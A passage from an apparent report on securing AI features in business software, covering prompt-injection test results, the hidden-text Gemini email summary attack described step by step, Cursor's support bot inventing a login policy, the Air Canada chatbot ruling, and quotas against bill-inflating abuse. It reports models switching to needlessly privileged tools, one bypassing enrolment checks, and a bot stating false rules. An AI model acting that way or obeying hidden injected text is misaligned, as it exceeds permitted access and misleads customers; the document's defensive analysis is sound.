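Three of the four models exceeded 90 percent in step-by-step mode. Planning improved the results of those three and made DeepSeek's slightly worse. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, the plan guided the model, but the model could still make calls that the plan did not contain. CaMeL also starts with a plan, but its interpreter runs only that plan.

These rates are far higher than the 39.9 percent that Shi and colleagues recorded for an undefended assistant on AgentDojo. The two tests used different models, tasks and attacks, so the difference doesn't show that real tools make attacks more likely to succeed. Zhang and colleagues also tested no defences, but their results show that a vendor cannot assume a recent, capable model will prevent misuse of its tools.

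Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, studied how models choose tools when there is no attacker. Each of their 544 simulated scenarios offers six tools that can all complete the task, three with ordinary privileges and three with more than the task needs. The ordinary tools fail on the first attempt with a temporary error, such as a lost connection. The researchers recorded whether the model tried the same tool again, switched to another ordinary tool or used one with excess privileges.

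Six of the 11 models used a needlessly strong tool in more than 30 percent of scenarios. The rate was 64.9 percent for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and below 10 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5. Temporary errors accounted for much of this overuse. GPT-5.2 started with a stronger tool in only five scenarios but switched to one in 48 others after one or two ordinary tools had failed. In one example, a small model trying to enrol a student hit a temporary error, then used an administrator's function that skipped every enrolment check.

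Yang and colleagues tried instructing models to prefer the least privileged tool and to retry before escalating. This helped, but less so once tools began to fail. Training models on good examples, then rewarding them for finishing with ordinary tools and penalising early escalation, worked better. Qwen3-8B's rate fell from 64.9 to 27.0 percent, with almost no loss on general tests.

General safety training can teach a model to refuse harmful requests without teaching it to choose the narrowest tool for harmless ones. In one small model, it cut the score for harmful behaviour from 41.9 to 6.7 percent, but the use of needlessly strong tools rose from 50.4 to 60.7 percent.

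Even after the specialised training, Qwen3-8B chose a more powerful tool than it needed in more than a quarter of scenarios. Leaving those tools out would have cut the rate to zero, and the model could still have completed every task because the ordinary tools always sufficed. In real products, an administrator sometimes needs the stronger function, but the vendor can put it behind a separate button instead of keeping it in the model's list in case ordinary tools fail.

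### Why the limit belongs in code

In Microsoft's terms, training a model to respect a limit is a probabilistic defence. Christodorescu and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a provable defence on a model trained this way, because attackers can search for inputs that get past it. A limit in code outside the model does not depend on what the model has read.

The permissions that code should enforce are hard to specify in advance for a general assistant, because its task is unknown until the user types it. A phone app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list its permissions before anyone installs it. In one example from Christodorescu and colleagues, a request to comment on a particular GitLab issue needs write access to one comment box and nothing else. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the software can either clear the conversation and start again, which is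 safe but loses the context, or change the permissions while untrusted text is still in the prompt.

Embedded features often avoid this problem, because a button such as "Summarise" lets the vendor set the limits based on the user's click, without a model to draft a policy or a solver to check it. The problem returns when the vendor adds a text box that accepts any request, as in version C. With buttons for the most common tasks, the vendor could reserve broad permissions for the few requests that need them.

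Limits on individual agents are not enough when agents can pass work to each other. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, argues that reviewing permissions one at a time misses what several agents can do together, for instance when one writes to a record that another reads. In one such case, ServiceNow's ticket-sorting agent got a more privileged agent to act for it. Parisel proposes mapping these connections before deployment, which would show the vendor where to add a check, but the proposal is theoretical and has no test results yet.

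*SkillScope* (2026) analysed 68,312 agent skills, which are packages of instructions and code from outside sources that extend an assistant, and confirmed that 6,590 of them (9.6 percent) could go beyond the user's task. Its automatic constraints cut the number of actions beyond the task by 88.6 percent.

### Remove tools, govern them or train the model

Removing tools gives vendors the firmest protection for the least engineering, because they don't have to write a policy or rely on tired users to judge approval requests. In February 2026, OpenAI began offering some ChatGPT users Lockdown Mode, a setting for people at high risk of attack that switches off or limits tools that could carry data out. At launch, for example, browsing used only stored copies of pages, so it sent no live requests to outside sites. OpenAI made the setting optional, presumably because most users would value the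 tools more than the protection.

Other proposals keep the tools and enforce rules around them. Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", published in October 2025, lists three properties: processing untrusted input, having access to private data or sensitive systems, and changing things or communicating externally. An agent should have at most two of these in one session, and a person should supervise it if it needs all three. The rule resembles the lethal trifecta but also covers changes to records, such as the altered addresses in Zenity's attack on Einstein. Version A of the ticket summariser has two of the properties, and Version B has all three until the vendor takes control of its links.

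In their 2025 paper on design patterns for language model agents, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues similarly argue that once a model has read untrusted text, the system should make it impossible for that text to trigger a consequential action. One of their patterns lets the model choose from a fixed list of actions but never shows it the results. Another settles the plan before the model reads any outside data, as CaMeL does. Each pattern gives up some flexibility for protection, and none suits every task.

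Supporters of better models and filters can point out that no rule about tool calls prevents a misleading summary or a biased recommendation, but a model that recognises hostile text might. Training also works for requests that nobody anticipated, and it doesn't take any functions away from the user. The gap between the best and worst models in Yang and colleagues' study, and the improvement after training, suggest that developers can greatly change how models respond to hostile text.

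So far the results do not support relying only on detecting or resisting hostile text. A detector in AgentDojo cut the attack success rate to about 8 percent, close to the result for choosing tools in advance, but its many false alarms made the assistant much less useful. In Zhang and colleagues' test, hostile text succeeded in more than 70 percent of cases against every model in both modes. Newer models may resist better, but a customer who asks what happens when they fail still needs to know what their permissions allow.

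For a feature with one known task, removing unnecessary tools is the best choice because the user loses nothing. A feature that has to act on what it reads needs enforced rules, and rules that check only addresses will miss private text sent to a permitted recipient. Training and filters are worth adding in both cases, mainly against attacks that don't use tools.

### The price in completed tasks

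The drawbacks of these restrictions are harder to determine. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) reports that the field has no agreed way to evaluate them, and recommends measuring wrongly blocked actions, delays and the burden on users as well as prevented attacks. A blocked action may only slow a task down, so completion rates can leave out much of what users dislike.

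In a product that handles 10,000 requests a month, CaMeL's seven-point loss would leave roughly 700 more tasks for workers to finish by hand. That is about 58 hours of work at five minutes per task. Undefended assistants also become less useful under attack. Most models in the 2024 AgentDojo tests completed 10 to 25 percentage points fewer tasks when attacked, but few products face an attack on every request. The vendor therefore has to weigh the 58 hours mainly against the leaks and false records that the restriction prevents.

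The average also doesn't show which tasks fail. A restriction may barely affect a help desk's summaries but remove most of the value from requests such as "do what this customer asks", where the next step depends on the ticket. AgentDojo's mix of banking, travel and office work can't predict which tasks will fail in another product. Before releasing a restriction, a vendor can replay past requests through it and record which ones it would have blocked.

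## Cursor's support bot and Gemini's email summaries, 2025: harm done by text alone

Progent, CaMeL and similar systems limit what a model can do with its tools. They have almost nothing to limit in a support bot that only answers questions, or a summariser like version A, because these features need only to read one text and write another. In 2025 Cursor's support bot misled users by accident, and a researcher showed how an outsider could make Gemini's email summaries mislead their readers.

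### The login policy that Cursor never had

Cursor is a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, made by the start-up Anysphere. In April 2025 some customers found that switching from one computer to another logged them out. Those who wrote to the support address received a reply from a bot, signed "Sam", that cited a new login policy Cursor did not have. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) reports that the reply described the logouts as "expected behavior" under this policy. According to eWeek, the reply also called the policy's limit of one device per subscription a "core security feature".

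Customers complained on Reddit and Hacker News. Goldman describes a wave of cancellations, and The Star's *AI is getting more powerful, but its hallucinations are getting worse* (2025), a reprint from the New York Times, also reports that some customers cancelled, but neither source gives a number.

Michael Truell, a co-founder, replied on Reddit that customers could use several machines and that the answer had come from a "front-line AI support bot". A bug that created unwanted sessions on slow connections appears to have caused the logouts, according to a report by The Register in Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*. Anysphere fixed the bug, refunded the developer who raised the issue, and began labelling AI replies to support emails.

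The harm came from one false sentence in an official-looking email. Nothing in these accounts suggests that the bot called a tool, changed a record or revealed private data, so removing plugins or permissions would not have changed that sentence.

With more access, the bot might have found signs of a fault in session logs or similar complaints, though it could not have given the right explanation because Anysphere's staff had not yet diagnosed the bug. Cursor has since given models more access in support work. *How technical support at Cursor uses Cursor*, by Fisher and Hudson, describes support engineers who connect a model to customer databases, event logs, Slack and internal troubleshooting guides through MCP servers. They compare the evidence with the relevant guide to decide whether a customer has found a bug or expected behaviour. An agent drafts the reply and removes internal details,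 and an engineer checks it before sending. The company estimates that its engineers now handle five to ten times as much work.

This design has all three parts of the lethal trifecta, so the engineer's review has to catch leaks as well as false answers.

Giving a model the right documents also doesn't guarantee a correct answer. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) reports that this has improved accuracy, though not to 100 percent. Vectara, which builds AI tools for businesses, tests how often models invent information when they summarise a news article they are given. The Star reports that rates in early 2025 ranged from 1 or 2 percent for some models to 14.3 percent for DeepSeek's R1. Those models are out of date, but even at a 1 percent rate, a help desk that produces 20,000 summaries a day would produce 200 containing invented information, without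 any attacker.

### Who answers for a chatbot's false statement

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, dealt with a similar error. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt used Air Canada's website to look for a flight to Toronto. According to the site's chatbot, customers who had already travelled could claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The airline's policy page ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets at the ordinary price and applied within a week, but the airline would not pay.

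Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information provided by its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, wrote that this in effect treated the chatbot as a "separate legal entity". He rejected the argument and held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether on a fixed page or in a chatbot's reply.

The legal ground was negligent misrepresentation. A customer has to show that the company owed a duty of care, that it carelessly made an untrue or misleading statement, and that the customer reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. Rivers awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. The sum is small, but a bot can repeat the same error to everyone who asks, and damages for 200 losses the size of Moffatt's would come to C$130,176.

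The decision is a limited guide to language models. It came from a tribunal, not a court, as Business Law Today points out, and it does not establish that the chatbot was a language model. Air Canada did not tell the tribunal how the chatbot worked, and *A Word of Caution*, a commentary by the law firm McMillan, notes that the decision leaves open whether it used AI at all. Moffatt's conversation took place almost three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. A security executive in Goldman's article nevertheless lists the case as an example of a hallucinating AI chatbot. Rivers's reasoning would apply whether or not the chatbot was a language model, because it depends on whose website gave the answer.

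*The Bot Gave Away the Store*, a law journal article, argues that American courts should go further and use apparent authority, the doctrine that binds a company to promises its agent seems entitled to make. A company liable for misrepresentation pays for the loss its statement caused, but under apparent authority it could have to keep the promise. The article argues that companies would then bear the risks of automation instead of passing them to customers. If courts agree, vendors will have even more reason to control what their bots may promise.

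### Fixed answers and a way to reach a person

A vendor can keep the model from writing policy statements. For questions about refunds, prices or account limits, the model only selects an entry from text that the company's staff have approved, and ordinary code returns that entry word for word. The model then cannot invent a rule, though it may select the wrong entry.

A simple version of this control might have missed messages from Cursor's customers, because they were reporting a fault, not asking about policy. The vendor therefore also has to check the reply. If a draft states a rule that matches no approved entry, the software can hold it for a member of staff. This check will miss some cases, because recognising that a sentence states a rule requires a judgement about language.

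Approved text can also be wrong. If Air Canada's chatbot was an older, scripted one, its false answer was probably prewritten text that nobody had updated. The safest arrangement is to keep one record of each policy and have both the web page and the bot display it, so they cannot contradict each other.

Linking to the source gives limited protection against a wrong answer. The words "bereavement fares" in the chatbot's reply linked to Air Canada's correct policy page, but Moffatt still relied on the reply. Rivers saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. A link lets a careful reader catch the error, but showing the relevant sentence of the policy next to the answer works better because it is harder to miss.

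When no approved answer fits, the customer needs a person, and some Cursor customers say they can't reach one. In *How to get a human reply*, a thread on the company's forum, a user reports that the AI assistant answered and closed three tickets in about ten days, despite a direct request for a human. In another thread, *Are the email addresses published by Cursor not manually processed?*, the advice in one reply is to ask explicitly for human review, which may take a few messages. These individual complaints don't show how often handover fails.

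In a third thread, *How do I contact human support for Cursor?*, a customer complained in 2026 that the automated agent had wrongly refused a refund they believed they were eligible for. The reply on the forum was that Cursor could not grant refunds outside its stated policy. The bot may therefore have been right, but the customer could not tell that from its "AI" label.

Software can pass a conversation to staff without waiting for the customer to insist. It can do so when no approved answer matches, when the customer disputes the reply, or when several customers report the same fault on the same day. The last trigger would have suited the Cursor case and also alerted the engineers to the bug. Handover takes staff time, which companies hope to save by using a bot, so the vendor has to decide which questions justify it. Handover is usually justified when the answer could lead a customer to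 cancel or buy a ticket.

### One email in, one summary out

Cursor's bot produced a false statement without an attacker's involvement. In July 2025, Mozilla's 0din programme, which pays researchers for reports of flaws in generative AI, published a way to falsify a summary deliberately. *Phishing For Gemini* (Figueroa, 2025) describes the attack, which targets the version of Google's Gemini assistant built into Gmail and Google's other office software. Figueroa, who manages the programme, credits the attack to an unnamed researcher, while SecurityWeek's *Google Gemini Tricked Into Showing Phishing Message Hidden in Email* credits it to Figueroa himself.

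The attack needs one email and one click on an ordinary button:

1. An outsider sends an email that includes instructions for the model, formatted so that the reader sees only blank space.
2. The recipient asks Gemini to summarise the email.
3. Gemini receives the hidden text along with the visible text, follows the instructions and adds a false security warning to the summary.
4. The recipient takes the warning for a message from Google and calls the telephone number in it.

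The 0din demonstration covered the first three steps. Its example used a false warning that someone had compromised the recipient's Gmail password. If the recipient called, the attacker could ask for the password.

Gemini called no tool and read only the email it was summarising. Version A of the ticket summariser has the same structure. No private data left through the model or the browser, and the email contained no links or attachments for a spam filter to examine. Removing links from summaries, the remedy for Slack AI's leak, would not have removed the telephone number. It would still have been worthwhile, because Startup Daily's *Scammers can now use Google Gemini for phishing as pretend AI* repeated the attack and got links to phishing sites into the false warning.

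Figueroa rates the attack's social impact as moderate. A criminal could send the email to many people at once, but each victim would have to request a summary, believe the warning and act on it. According to TechBriefly (2025), Google said that it was strengthening its defences and had seen no evidence of this attack in the wild. It did not say that it had fixed the flaw. Google had published mitigations after similar reports in 2024, but the technique still worked in July 2025.

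### Keeping a summary true to its source

Figueroa proposes several controls that differ in reliability. The best one removes invisible text before the model receives the email. Ordinary code does this every time, and the user loses nothing because they could not see the text. Another adds an instruction to ignore hidden text, but this relies on the same model that followed the attacker's instructions. A third scans the summary for telephone numbers, web addresses and urgent security language. This would catch the 0din example but also flag an accurate summary of a supplier's email that asks for a call back.

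A vendor can make that scan more precise by using code to delete any telephone number, address or sum of money in the summary that does not appear in the email's visible text. This would have removed the telephone number from the false warning without removing the one in the accurate summary.

Neither control stops hostile text that the reader could see but probably won't read, such as a paragraph at the bottom of a long ticket. If the product shows each sentence of the summary beside the passage it came from, a worker can see that the customer wrote the supposed security alert. The product can also show real security alerts in a separate part of the screen where the model cannot write. But people ask for summaries to avoid reading the original, so many will not look at the source unless the software flags something unusual.

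Least privilege does help in one respect, because a model that reads fewer texts gives an attacker fewer places to plant instructions. If one ticket in 1,000 is hostile, a summary of one ticket has a 0.1 percent chance of drawing on hostile text, while an answer that uses 50 random tickets has a 4.9 percent chance (1 − 0.999⁵⁰). In version A a hostile ticket can corrupt only its own summary, but in version B it can also corrupt answers about other customers' tickets.

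Figueroa expects the technique to work wherever Gemini receives outsiders' text, including documents and file searches. He warns that an attacker with one hijacked account could spread it to thousands of people through newsletters and automated ticket emails. A vendor can narrow the input by leaving out quoted replies, signatures and attachments unless the user asks for them, but it has to keep the email itself, because that is what the user wants summarised. Narrowing the input can also cause errors, as the Cursor case suggests, because a model that sees too little may invent what is missing.

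### Running up the bill

A user can also harm a vendor by running up its model bill, whatever the model writes. Providers usually charge for each token a model reads or writes, so every request costs the vendor money, and longer text costs more. OWASP's 2025 list calls this risk "unbounded consumption" and keeps it separate from excessive agency. The user may want to hurt the vendor, or may only be using a support chat box to get essays and code for free.

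The monthly bill is easy to estimate:

monthly cost = requests × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price)

Suppose a provider's list price is $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Prices vary widely between models, so a vendor would need to substitute its own. An ordinary ticket summary might use 2,000 input tokens and 200 output tokens, which costs 0.9 cents. At 20,000 summaries a day, the vendor pays $5,400 in a 30-day month.

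Suppose one user runs a script that sends a request every ten seconds, each containing 100,000 tokens of text and asking for a 4,000-token answer. At 36 cents per request, the script's 259,200 requests in a month add $93,312 to the bill, about 17 times the cost of all the honest use.

The script needs no plugin, private data or permission beyond the right to use the feature, so the only privilege to remove is the feature itself. Plugin-free design does limit the cost of each request to the cost of its own text. When a model chains tools, one click can run it many times, and each run may include everything from the earlier ones. Even without chaining, though, the attacker decides how many requests to send.

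### Quotas for each user and tenant

Limiting the length and number of requests brings the cost down quickly. The table uses the same prices and a cap of 8,000 input and 500 output tokens per request, four times the length of the ordinary ticket.

| Limits in force | Most that the attacker can spend in a month |
|---|---|
| None, with the script above | $93,312 |
| Length cap only, same script | $8,165 |
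| Length cap and 200 requests a day for each user | $189 |
| Length cap and 1,000 requests a day for each tenant, if the attacker controls many of its users | $945 |

The vendor needs both quotas. With only a tenant quota, one user could use up the whole allowance by mid-morning and leave colleagues without the feature. An attacker who can create accounts inside a tenant could get around a user quota on its own by adding more accounts. Even with both, someone who opens 50 free trials gets 50 tenants and can spend $47,250. Trial tenants should therefore have much smaller allowances, and the vendor should require some proof of identity before raising them.

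A spending limit for the whole product is the last protection against an attacker who runs up the vendor's bill. Once the attacker has used up the budget, the vendor has to switch off the feature for everyone or pay more. An alert at half the usual monthly spend, if it comes in the first week, gives staff time to find and block the account responsible.

User quotas don't cover work that starts automatically. If the help desk summarises every new ticket, a stranger can run up the bill by filing thousands of long tickets without using any worker's quota. The vendor can wait to summarise a ticket until a worker opens it and asks for a summary, or set a limit for each sender. It can also store a finished summary and reuse it until the ticket changes, as long as the code checks the reader's permissions each time.

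These limits sometimes affect honest users. A worker clearing a backlog may reach 200 summaries, and a long dispute may exceed 8,000 tokens. If the software cuts a long ticket without telling the worker, the summary can leave out the customer's latest message, which is another false output. The software should instead show which part it has summarised and let the worker request the rest, which would use more of the quota.
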